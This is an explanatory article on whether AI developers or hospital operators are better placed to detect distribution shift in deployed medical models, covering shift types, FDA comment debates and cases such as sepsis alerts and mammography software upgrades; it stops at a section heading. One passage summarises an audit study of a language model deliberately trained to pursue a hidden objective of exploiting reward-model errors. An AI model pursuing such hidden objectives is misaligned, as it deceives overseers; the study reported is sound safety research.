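# Who can detect distribution shift in deployed AI, the developer or the operator

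## Distribution shift and what each party knows about it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a developer used to train or test a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. When the difference develops over time, practitioners usually call it drift. A model's measured accuracy holds only for cases like those it was tested on. When the cases change, the model keeps returning answers in the same format and often with the same apparent confidence, so users can rely on it for months without noticing a problem.

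The developer and the operator of an AI model are both in a position to notice distribution shift. The developer, called the provider in European Union law and the manufacturer in medical-device law, trains and supplies the model. The operator, called the deployer in EU law, uses it on real cases, such as a hospital's X-rays or a bank's loan applications. Sometimes one company is both, but more often they are separate organisations, and each has only part of what it needs to detect a shift.

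### One classifier, many hospitals

Suppose a company trains a model to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays and sells it to fifty hospitals. Each X-ray x has a correct label y, which is a physician's eventual diagnosis of pneumonia or no pneumonia. The training data are a sample from a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of every combination of X-ray and diagnosis. Each hospital has its own joint distribution, and distribution shift means that a hospital's distribution differs from the one behind the training data.

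*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) opens with an example in which a team trains a pneumonia predictor in August on data where 0.1% of patients have the disease. For several months it flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%. The model is the same, so the images must have changed. The rise could mean that pneumonia has become more common or that the images have changed in some other way, and the model may no longer be accurate. Lipton and colleagues point out that nobody can settle these questions from unlabelled images alone without assuming something about how P(x, y) changes.

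The usual assumptions come from two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of a diagnosis given the image, and P(x | y) is the probability of an image given the diagnosis.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a hospital replaces its scanner and the new images have different contrast, but the correct diagnosis for any given image does not change. *CheXstray* (2022), a study of drift monitoring for medical imaging, gives new imaging protocols, software updates and changing patient demographics as other causes.

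In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. In a hospital, the standard cause is a winter outbreak, when more patients have pneumonia but the disease looks the same as before. P(y | x) changes too. If a pattern on the image is twenty times as common among pneumonia patients as among everyone else, then by Bayes' rule a patient with that pattern has about a 2% chance of having pneumonia when 0.1% of patients have it, and about a 51% chance when 5% do. A classifier with August's base rate built into it will therefore score January's patients too low, which is why Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate in their story is above the model's estimate of 5%.

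Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers that a new base rate does not explain. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of patchy ground-glass opacity, a hazy pattern on chest X-rays that physicians would once have labelled bacterial pneumonia but might label COVID-19 pneumonia after 2020. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) strictly defines concept drift as a change in P(y | x) with no change in P(x). The causes it gives for hospitals include new treatment guidelines and a feedback loop in which patients whom a model marks as high-risk receive extra care, avoid readmission, and are then recorded as low-risk.

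Under the strict definition, distribution shift can occur without any change in the inputs, so anyone who monitors only inputs can miss it. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of all cats becoming "dogs" overnight and all dogs "cats", while the photographs stay the same. Every answer would then be wrong, and comparing photographs could not reveal the change.

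Real events seldom involve only one type of shift. When COVID-19 reached Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Ontario, a previously uncommon lung pattern became frequent while public-health policy cut visits for other diseases. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses "data drift" loosely for all of these changes. For imaging specifically, *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) proposes "acquisition shift" for changes in how staff take the images, "prevalence shift" for changes in how common a disease is, and "annotation shift" for changes in how experts define the classes.

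Distribution shift can also be present from the start of deployment. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (2026) distinguishes temporal drift from "setting drift", the mismatch that arises when a model is used somewhere unlike the place its training data came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how large this mismatch can be in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from an Indiana network. They scored their models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. A model trained on both the New York and NIH images scored 0.931 on new patients from those two places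 and 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

Much of the higher score came from a shortcut. Ranking patients by which of the two hospitals they came from, without looking at the X-ray, scored 0.861, and the networks could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. Models trained on one hospital alone did about as well in Indiana as at that hospital, though Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases to test them on. But a new customer for the pooled model would have faced distribution shift from the first day. The developer's test score would not have revealed it, and the customer would have had no earlier period of its own to compare with.

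### Four tasks that share a name

People use "detecting shift" to mean at least four different tasks: noticing that the data changed, establishing that performance fell, finding the cause, and repairing the model. An organisation that does one of these well may be unable to do the next.

Dolin and colleagues treat noticing a change and establishing a fall in performance as separate statistical tests. The first checks whether the distribution is the same before and after deployment. The second takes a performance measure M, such as accuracy, and checks whether M(before) − M(after) exceeds a threshold τ, the largest drop the user will tolerate. Inputs can be compared without labels, but the performance test, as they frame it, needs labels from live cases, which often arrive late, cost money or never come. Somebody must also choose τ, which is a judgement about patients that statistics alone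 cannot settle.

The two tests can disagree. At Trillium, Kore and colleagues compared images and model outputs from successive periods and detected the first COVID-19 wave after a delay, while the classifier's AUC stayed roughly level. The shift may still have hurt performance on some conditions, because the AUC was averaged over 14 of them, and in the team's simulated shifts the scores for single conditions changed when the averages barely did. The labels also came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and a shift can affect that software too. The opposite disagreement can also happen, as in the cats and dogs example.

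Noticing a change also helps keep the performance test representative. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that tests its model each month on 90 men and 10 women because those are the proportions among its patients. If the patient proportions reverse but the sample stays the same, measured performance will not change even as the true error rate rises.

Finding the cause of a shift is harder, and Kore and colleagues found no trustworthy automated way to do it. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) offer a partial solution in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. Their procedure estimates the new disease rate from the model's outputs, resamples the older reference images to match that rate, and compares them with the live images again. If the difference disappears, a change in disease rate explains it. If it persists, the images themselves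 have changed, and a further check on the outputs shows whether the disease rate changed as well. The method worked on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, but it can't identify concept drift. It also reports only the type of shift, such as covariate shift, while the person who has to fix the problem wants to know the specific cause, such as a change of scanners in radiology.

The right repair depends on correctly identifying the cause of the shift. A change in disease rate often needs only a light recalibration of the model's outputs. A new scanner may call for further training or for image harmonisation, which adjusts the new images to resemble the old. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that recalibrating for disease rate when the real cause is a scanner can badly degrade the model. For severe concept drift, *Environment and Distribution Shift* offers little better than collecting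 new labels and training from scratch. A hospital can always switch the model off instead, without anyone's help.

### Who holds what

The four tasks draw on seven kinds of knowledge. The table shows who normally has each kind when a hospital installs a finished product on its own computers.

| Knowledge | Developer | Operator | Chief use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes | Rarely | Noticing change, repair |
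| Model internals (weights and intermediate values) | Yes | Rarely | Noticing change, repair |
| Known failure modes | Yes | As far as the developer discloses them | Finding the cause |
| Live inputs | Only if the operator sends them | Yes | Noticing change |
| Local context (equipment, guidelines, patients) | Rarely | Yes | Finding the cause |
| Labels for live cases | Rarely | Often, but late and incomplete | Establishing a fall in performance |
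| Comparison across sites | Yes, if many operators send data | Only among its own sites | Finding the cause |

The developer's advantage in the upper rows is well documented. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal tests, but they leave much of this undisclosed. The report covers general-purpose AI and focuses mainly on policymakers, but a hospital buying a classifier is in much the same position.

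The operator knows more about changes at its own site. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, lists new treatment guidelines and a switch of laboratory hardware among the changes that can make predictions fail. A hospital knows about such changes from purchase orders and staff memos, while a developer would have to ask. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) write that workshop participants complained of "information asymmetry in monitoring". They also cite earlier research indicating that developers and hosts have only partial information after release.

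Comparison across sites deserves more attention than it gets, because a single operator cannot tell from its own records whether a change is local or widespread. If flagged cases jump at forty of the fifty hospitals in the week after a software update, the update is the likely cause, whereas if they jump at only one, someone should contact that hospital to find out what changed there.

Some methods need information from both the developer and the hospital. The estimator that Lipton and colleagues propose for label shift combines the model's error pattern on labelled training data, which the developer usually has, with the model's average output on live cases, which the hospital usually has.

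### How the supply arrangement changes the table

When software runs at the operator's site, the developer sees live use only through telemetry, the data the operator's system sends back.

A hosted model runs on computers belonging to the developer or a cloud company, and the operator sends it live inputs over a network. The developer may not be allowed to look at those inputs, or may not learn much from them. The operator, meanwhile, can no longer be certain which model it is using. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to hosted models, stresses that deployers, regulators and outside evaluators can act only on what is externally available. That uncertainty undermines the reasoning in the January story, which began from the fact that the model was the same. With a hosted model, a jump from 0.1% to 5% might come from the patients, the scanner or an unannounced update.

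When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model. Operators gain access to its internals, though usually not to the training data, and the developer can no longer see any of the model's use. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues report called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". A developer that finds a fault can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

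A company that is both developer and operator has, in principle, the information available to both. A bank that builds its own credit model has the training data, the live applications and, eventually, the defaults. But the people who hold these data may not talk to each other. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists fragmented ownership, siloed expertise and unclear accountability among the obstacles to monitoring. A hospital can also become partly a developer by training an existing model further on its own images, as the Trillium researchers did with an X-ray model and 10,000 of the hospital system's images.

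### Three positions

Some hold that the developer should detect distribution shift, because it knows the training data and the model's weaknesses and can compare many customers. Others would give the work to the operator, because it has the live cases, the local knowledge and most of the outcomes. A third view is that the two should share the work, with independent help, because neither has enough of the information and each may have reasons not to look.

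One factual question in this disagreement is whether detection needs the training data. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a monitor, D3M, that doesn't need training data once it is running. According to the paper, earlier monitors based on shift or on disagreement between models do need that data, and privacy rules may forbid keeping it available indefinitely. If monitors like D3M work well enough in practice, the operator's largest handicap, not having the training data, will matter less.

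Without using labels, D3M is also meant to separate harmful shift, which worsens a model's performance by a stated measure, from harmless shift. If that is possible in general, a developer with good telemetry could detect most harmful shift remotely. Otherwise, whoever learns the outcomes has to take part. The developer's ability to detect shift also depends on how much live use it sees, which varies with the supply arrangement.

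The remaining question is who has the staff, money and legal duty to look for distribution shift. Participants in the NIST workshops asked "Who should do monitoring?", and Rao and colleagues list this as an open question.

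## The case for the developer

The case for the developer is that it knows the training data and the model's weaknesses, and can observe the model across many customers. It also employs people who understand the model, and is usually the only party that can retrain it when a shift harms performance. If all of this holds, making the operator responsible for detecting shift means that the party who knows less about the model has to find the problem and then report it to the party that could have recognised it sooner.

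### What the developer has

Suppose the company that sells a pneumonia classifier to fifty hospitals trained it mostly on images from fixed X-ray machines. In testing, the classifier got 95% of images from fixed machines right, but only 70% of the few from portable machines. If a hospital starts using portable machines for most of its inpatients, the company's engineers will see the danger as soon as they hear of the change. The hospital's staff know about the machines but have no particular reason to connect them with the classifier.

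Developers' knowledge of their models does not reliably reach users. The College of American Pathologists (2025), which accredits laboratories, told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that laboratories need clear information from developers about a model's development data, performance and limitations. It also asked for detailed case tables from developers' internal validation studies, showing how the AI and human experts did on the same cases. A laboratory could use such a table to look among its own slides for the kinds of case the model had got wrong.

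A developer with fifty customers can also compare them, but so can others. The American College of Radiology (2025) runs a registry called Assess-AI, which records model versions, outputs and agreement with radiologists' reports at participating hospitals. It compares each site with national figures, including figures for other companies' models that do the same job, which a developer could not get from its own customers' data.

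The argument from expertise is mostly about scale. One team at the company can build a monitor for all fifty hospitals, which would otherwise each need their own team. The American Hospital Association (2025) warns that some hospitals, particularly rural and safety-net ones, may lack the staff or resources for continuing measurement, and that many of these have not deployed AI tools as a result. But although the company's specialists know the model, they don't know the hospital. In the American College of Radiology's account of monitoring, software flags a performance problem and local experts then work out the cause.

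The developer's position is strongest on retraining, which requires the model's weights, suitable data and, for a medical device, often the regulator's permission. A manufacturer can get the FDA's permission for specified changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. A hospital that buys a finished product normally cannot retrain the model.

Still, one party can detect a fault in a model and another can repair it. The American College of Radiology describes hospitals that find a drop in performance, notify the vendor, audit cases to confirm the cause and, if patients are at risk, suspend the tool in the meantime. The better reason for the developer to do both is that repair requires evidence of what changed, so a developer that receives only a complaint will have to ask for the cases anyway.

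### An experiment with and without inside knowledge

Experiments on language models provide some evidence on the value of a developer's knowledge. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately gave a model a flaw, then asked four teams to investigate the model while knowing nothing about the flaw or the training.

The flaw concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of a human judge and make mistakes that the language model can learn to exploit. The researchers first trained their model on information about such mistakes, for example that reward models supposedly prefer recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The finished model tended to produce the kinds of answer that, according to this information, reward models score highly, including kinds that the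 second stage of training had never rewarded.

Three teams had the training data and access to the model's internals, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included searching the training data, probing the model with unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's intermediate values into parts that people can sometimes interpret. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, much like a customer of a hosted model, and did not find it.

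One team is weak evidence, and because this one had neither the data nor the internals, we can't tell from its failure which mattered more. The experiment also tests knowledge of a model's flaws rather than detection of shift, since the teams had no live cases to monitor and nothing in the set-up changed over time. It is indirectly relevant to shift because someone who knows a model's flaws has a better idea which changes to look for.

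None of the three successful teams had trained the model, which further complicates the case for the developer. They succeeded because they had the developer's materials, and an operator or outside auditor with the same materials might have done as well.

### Hospitals and device makers reply to the FDA

The question of who should monitor came up publicly in September 2025, when the FDA requested comments on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) proposed no rule. The agency asked which metrics and data sources hospitals and companies already use, what prompts them to look more closely, and how they respond when performance falls. It received more than 100 comments, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

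The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 member hospitals and other health care organisations, argued that vendors "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell." Its main reason was that many AI systems are black boxes, which makes it harder for hospitals to find their flaws. It wanted the FDA to develop monitoring standards for vendors, including performance metrics, thresholds for further evaluation and a requirement to tell users how the tool is performing. Depending on a device's risk, the manufacturer might have to revalidate it periodically or monitor it continuously.

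Manufacturers already report malfunctions, injuries and deaths to an FDA database. One of the association's proposals was to add an entry for distribution shift between a device's training data and the population it actually serves. To fill in that entry, manufacturers would need to compare their training data with live data held by hospitals, but the association did not offer to send them that data.

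The American College of Surgeons similarly supported monitoring after sale but wanted vendors to be responsible for it, not surgeons or other clinicians, MedTech Dive reports. Both groups have an obvious interest here, since monitoring costs money and a duty on vendors spares their members the expense. The American Hospital Association also asked the FDA to exempt clinical decision support and administrative tools from monitoring standards, which would leave nobody with a new duty to monitor them. One reason was that the law already excludes certain decision support tools from the definition of a medical device.

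Patients asked instead to see the results. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist who lives with a chronic condition, wanted companies to disclose when they update a model and how AI tools contribute to decisions about a patient's care. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights nonprofit, pointed to harms that seldom appear in the usual metrics, such as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why a care plan changed. MedTech Dive quotes both. Downing's examples count against relying on the developer alone, because a company will not learn from comparing inputs and outputs that a patient had to come back for a second scan.

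Unlike some other medical groups, the College of American Pathologists wanted pathologists to do the monitoring themselves, as an extension of what laboratories already do. US rules require laboratories to run quality control at least daily when an assay is in use and to verify its calibration every six months, and the college considered that timetable suitable for AI devices too. It wanted developers to provide better information to make this monitoring possible. Laboratories may be unusual in this respect, since they have decades of practice checking instruments that other companies built.

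The American College of Radiology took a position between the two, asking the FDA to count participation in a registry like its own towards manufacturers' commitments to monitor their products after sale. Likewise, AMIA, a medical informatics association, asked for continuous monitoring and for institutions to share data, according to its newsletter, *Washington Download* (2025).

The device makers objected more to new rules than to monitoring itself. AdvaMed, their largest US trade group, said that existing quality-system regulations already provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance after sale, and that duplicating them could harm both safety and innovation. These regulations bind manufacturers, so AdvaMed and the hospitals in effect agree that the developer is responsible for some monitoring, but disagree about whether the current rules describe that responsibility well enough.

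RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* quotes the list of rules that the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA) had in mind. The rules cover monitoring feedback, handling complaints, controlling products that fail their specifications, and making improvements, partly through postmarket surveillance. The endoscope maker Olympus added that manufacturers already assess device logs and complaints.

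These rules allow a company to look for shift, but as MDMA summarises them, they don't require it to compare live cases with training data. They also rely on feedback, and people complain only when they notice a fault. When a shift makes a classifier less accurate, a hospital may see no fault to report until outcomes arrive and someone checks them.

The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The system therefore catches faulty products, but these figures do not settle whether the present rules suffice. Weak testing before sale explains the early recalls at least as well as drift does,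 and the count leaves out any shift that nobody noticed.

### Can a locked model be left alone?

MDMA also said that locked models, which do not change by themselves after release, may carry lower risk and may not need postmarket monitoring. It said that models that keep learning from new data could need special measures. Since MDMA also said that every device is already subject to general controls, it presumably meant that locked models need no monitoring beyond those.

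The claim has some merit. Locking a model removes one possible cause of trouble and, as in the January pneumonia example, makes the others easier to find. But it does nothing to keep the cases the same. A model's expected error is

E[ℓ(f(x), y)], averaged over P(x, y)

where f is the model and ℓ is the cost of answering f(x) when the correct answer is y. Locking fixes f and leaves P(x, y) free to change.

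If a classifier correctly classifies 95% of X-rays from fixed machines and 70% of those from portable ones, its overall accuracy is 92.5% at a hospital where 10% of images come from portable machines. If the portable share rises to 60%, overall accuracy falls to 80%, even though the model has not changed.

The FDA had made the same point in the request that MDMA was answering, which named changes in clinical practice, patient demographics, data inputs and infrastructure as possible causes of worse performance. None of these requires the model to change. The American College of Radiology wrote that performance varies with scanner updates, protocols and patient mix, and that patterns of use affect it "even when the underlying model remains the same." *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025), a think-tank paper, likewise argues that testing before sale is necessary but not sufficient,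 because gradual changes in the data can take time to cause visible problems.

A locked model may even be more exposed to gradual change than one that keeps learning, since it cannot adapt, though a model that keeps learning has its own dangers, such as training on misleading outcomes. AdvaMed does not rest its case on this distinction. Its statement of principles (AdvaMed, 2024) called existing rules fully able to ensure safety for both locked and adaptive AI, which at least accepts that locked models belong under postmarket rules. The example of the portable machines is a counterexample to MDMA's suggestion that a locked model might need no monitoring.

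### What the FDA has done since

The FDA has not yet said who should look for drift. In August 2026 it asked for advice on postmarket monitoring, among other topics, in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, meaning models that produce text or images (FDA, 2026). The paper, which contains 26 questions, isn't guidance, as Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

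Many generative devices run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trained, and this complicates the case for the developer. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten, notes that monitoring may have to cover the foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own model. The manufacturer may not know what the foundation model's training data contained, so for that part of its product it may lack the knowledge that is supposed to qualify it to detect shift.

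On 1 October 2026 the FDA published its guidance plans for the coming fiscal year. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the top priorities include finalising its January 2025 draft guidance on how manufacturers should manage AI devices over their whole life, and drafting guidance on generative AI. RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* reports that AdvaMed and MDMA, which represent device makers, wanted the 2025 draft to treat simple and complex devices differently. The American College of Radiology, commenting on the same draft, asked the FDA to review manufacturers' plans for helping each hospital validate a device on site.

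The FDA has also contracted ECRI, a healthcare safety nonprofit, to monitor how AI devices perform in real use, as ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December 2026. Two weeks earlier, ECRI's chief executive was looking for hospitals to help build a way of measuring devices over time, but gave no timetable (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, a blog post by Yesil (2026), adds that recruitment will run to March 2027 and that the project will analyse 12 months of data and publish dashboards. The project tests monitoring by an independent body with hospitals' help, and does not change manufacturers' duties.

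### A developer without telemetry

The main objection to relying on the developer is that it may have a reference sample from its training data but no live cases to compare with it. If a hospital runs the classifier on its own computers and sends no telemetry, the company's engineers can say that switching to portable machines would be dangerous, but they cannot tell whether the hospital has switched.

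Most of the developer's other advantages depend on the same data. A company can't compare fifty sites if none of them send it data, and its specialists can do little if they never see how the model is used. Rao and colleagues name the lack of information sharing about data, model components and incidents as an obstacle to every kind of monitoring they examined. According to the American College of Radiology, some vendors have agreements that let them use hospitals' images and final reports to improve later versions. The College's own registry, however, leaves the images at the hospital and collects only limited, de-identified data.

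A developer also cannot avoid the problem by sending every hospital the same test cases. Laboratories have long checked ordinary tests this way, using identical specimens sent to many sites. The College of American Pathologists warns that the method may fail for AI, because a model's performance depends on the statistical details of local data, and a drift in those data may not show up in results on outside cases. A locked classifier should give the same answers to the same test images every month, even if the hospital's patients have changed.

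The developer could instead send its reference sample, or a statistical summary of it, to each hospital and let the hospital make the comparison on its own computers. That would avoid moving patients' data, but the hospital would then be the one detecting the shift.

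## The case for the operator

Some people think the operator should do most of the detection, not just the comparison with a reference sample. They argue that many shifts begin with something the operator does, such as installing a scanner, changing how staff code diagnoses or taking on a new group of patients. The operator's staff know about the change before the developer does, and often before it happens. They also see every live input, eventually learn many of the outcomes, and can switch off a failing model the same day.

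### Changes that start in the hospital

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, lists common causes of shift in hospitals. Managers cause several of them, for instance by buying new devices, replacing the electronic record system or merging with another provider. Doctors cause others, such as when they adopt a new order set (a standard bundle of tests ordered together).

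A developer would struggle to guess how some of these changes affect a model. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model that researchers had trained to use laboratory tests and vital signs to predict deaths in intensive care. Its accuracy suddenly dropped because a replacement data-management program recorded identical measurements slightly differently. Once the researchers adjusted the input data, the model worked with both programs.

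Order sets can mislead a model in a less obvious way. The supplement cites a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result. Doctors usually order a test because something worries them, so the order is informative. If a hospital adds the test to a routine order set, patients nobody is worried about will get it too, and the model may score them as high-risk. The doctor who wrote the order set would know why the number of tests had risen, whereas an engineer at the developer might see only the increase.

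The operator's advantage is in local changes. Other causes on the list come from outside the hospital, and the operator doesn't learn of those any sooner than the developer. When US health care moved from the ICD-9 system of diagnosis codes to ICD-10, one in six diagnostic categories immediately changed in frequency by more than 20%, according to a study of insurance claims from over 18 million adults. The move was nationwide, so any competent developer would have known about it.

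For planned changes, early knowledge is more useful than fast detection. Someone who compares live cases with a reference sample has to wait until enough changed cases have arrived, but a hospital that plans to replace its scanners can test the model on images from the new ones first. Finlayson and colleagues recommend checks of this kind. For example, before a new record system goes live, the hospital should review the mapping of each variable that a model uses. When a model moves to a new clinical setting, the hospital can first run it with its outputs hidden from clinicians.

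They also want clinicians to report predictions that conflict with their own judgement. A doctor who examines the patient has information that may never enter the model, so her disagreement can be an early sign of trouble. The developer will not learn of the disagreement from telemetry unless someone records it.

### Who wants operators to do more

Under the NHS guidance *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)*, last reviewed in September 2024, health organisations in Great Britain that adopt digital technology should monitor continuously for drift. They should report concerns to the developer and, through the Yellow Card system, to the regulator of medicines and medical devices. They also have to assess the effects of any update the developer makes. In England and Wales, this monitoring is a legal requirement under DCB0160, a standard for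 managing clinical risk when organisations deploy health IT.

Under the guidance, the developer remains legally responsible for a medical device's safety, including surveillance after sale, and the adopter has a responsibility to help. But the NHS also warns adopters that nobody has settled who is liable for harm from these technologies, so they should not assume that the developer will be liable for all of it.

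The guidance also covers products that developers no longer support, which adopters need to monitor with particular care. These products may be the clearest case for the operator. If the company that trained the pneumonia classifier closes, its fifty hospitals can keep running the model, but no developer will be checking for shift.

In the United States, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, went further than the NHS. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, had asked the public how to make AI accountable. The think tank replied that regulators should focus on operators, who "make the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society." NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) quotes this comment among the good reasons to hold operators accountable. The agency concluded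 that developers and operators should both be accountable and should share information with each other.

The Center for Data Innovation's comment is about whom regulators should oversee, not who can detect a shift. A hospital may fully control how it uses a classifier and still be unable to measure the classifier's accuracy. But the two questions are connected, because the operator's decisions determine which cases the model receives. A hospital that starts using an adult X-ray model on children has caused the shift itself and could have prevented it.

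Three incidents from health care allow a closer look at what operators notice in practice.

### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

Hospitals use software to warn staff early of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic Systems, scores each patient's chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours from 0 to 100. The University of Michigan's hospital had set it to send an alert at a score of 6, according to the university's own account, Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals*. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses had reported getting far too many.

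*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later compared alerts at Michigan and three other health systems three weeks before and three weeks after each system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, because hospitals had cancelled planned surgery. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert therefore rose from 9% to 21%.

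The absence of surgical patients, who are healthier on average, explains only part of this rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The model must have scored the remaining patients as sicker. It is less clear whether they were closer to sepsis. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts at Michigan spurious and write that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. Wong and colleagues, writing a few months later, did not measure accuracy and thought that sicker patients could account for the higher share. Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan committee that oversees clinical AI, is an author of both papers. So the hospital knew that the model's behaviour had changed, but no published figure shows that its performance fell.

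Nurses noticed the problem from their own workload, but tracking the share of patients with an alert might have revealed it sooner. Across the 24 hospitals, that share had reached 15% in the third week after the first case. The total number of alerts was then only about 9% higher than before because the wards were emptying, so anyone watching only the total could easily have dismissed the increase.

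The hospital could guess the cause without Epic's help, because everyone knew about the pandemic. Fixing the problem was harder. Michigan could have raised the alert threshold, but it could not have chosen a new one with any confidence without knowing which alerts were correct. It could switch the alerts off on its own, but it would then lose any correct ones.

Epic has since released a second version of the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, with large differences between institutions, and most alerts were still false alarms. The study recommended that each institution validate the model locally.

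### A software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

Researchers in Aberdeen retrospectively tested Mia, a commercial AI tool that reads mammograms, on images from 55,916 women in a regional screening programme between April 2016 and March 2019. The programme had recalled 5.0% of the women for further tests. Mia would have recalled 47.7% at the threshold that its developer, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had set in advance. The threshold was poorly matched to the site from the first day, and Kheiron calculated a new one from part of the Scottish data.

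The new threshold also exposed a jump in Mia's recall rate on four of the programme's five mammography machines, on a different date for each machine during the three years. Mia had not changed, but information stored with the images linked each jump to an upgrade of the machine's own software from version 1.7 to version 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% on the old software and from 23.8% to 38.6% on the new. The first human reader's rate stayed between 2.5% and 7.9% throughout. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) note in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* that the upgrade changed the sharpness of the images in a way people could hardly see.

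Nobody noticed the jumps as they happened, because Mia was not yet in use. The researchers found them years later by plotting recall rates by month and machine. A screening service that used Mia live could have made the same plot and would probably have noticed within a month or two that the tool was flagging three times as many women. The radiologists could not have warned of the problem by looking at the images.

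The explanation came from the hospital's own files. Engineers had upgraded the machines on different dates, and a change in the women attending was unlikely to have coincided with each upgrade. But the researchers knew of no differences between the machines when they began the study. Nobody had thought to connect the version numbers with the AI tool, although the image files already contained them. An operator benefits from learning of local changes early only if whoever arranges an upgrade tells whoever is responsible for the model.

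Fixing Mia required work from both the health service and the developer, Kheiron. The health service supplied 16,204 sets of images, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer, and then 35 more cancer cases from after the upgrade. Kheiron used them to set a separate threshold for each software version. With these thresholds, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of the women in the remaining data and 91.4% of those whose cancers screening had found. The first reader recalled 5.4% and 86.1%, respectively. The researchers suggested that developers could let screening centres adjust the threshold themselves, but expected many centres to lack the data or expertise to do so.

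Mackenzie and colleagues have since examined how often such differences arise. They collected settings from 498 mammography systems across the UK, using test-object images that physicists already take for routine quality control. Each model of machine had between two and seven software versions in use within about a year. Some settings also varied by local choice. Siemens machines, for example, ran at 80% to 150% of the standard X-ray dose, which the company's engineer can change at a screening unit's request. Hospital physicists therefore already collect much of the information that could explain a sudden change in an AI tool's recall rate. Mackenzie and colleagues divide responsibility among AI suppliers, equipment makers, screening units and physicists, so a unit that wants to monitor its AI tool has to bring several organisations together.

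*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a recent trial deployment of Google's mammography system at 12 NHS sites, which covered 9,266 cases without affecting patients' care and revealed a distribution shift. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* reports that the researchers monitored recall rates and adjusted the threshold during the study, without having to wait for anyone to develop cancer. But the images went to a system on Google's cloud, so the trial shows what a developer can do when it receives live cases as much as what a hospital can do.

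### Rejected eye photographs in Thailand

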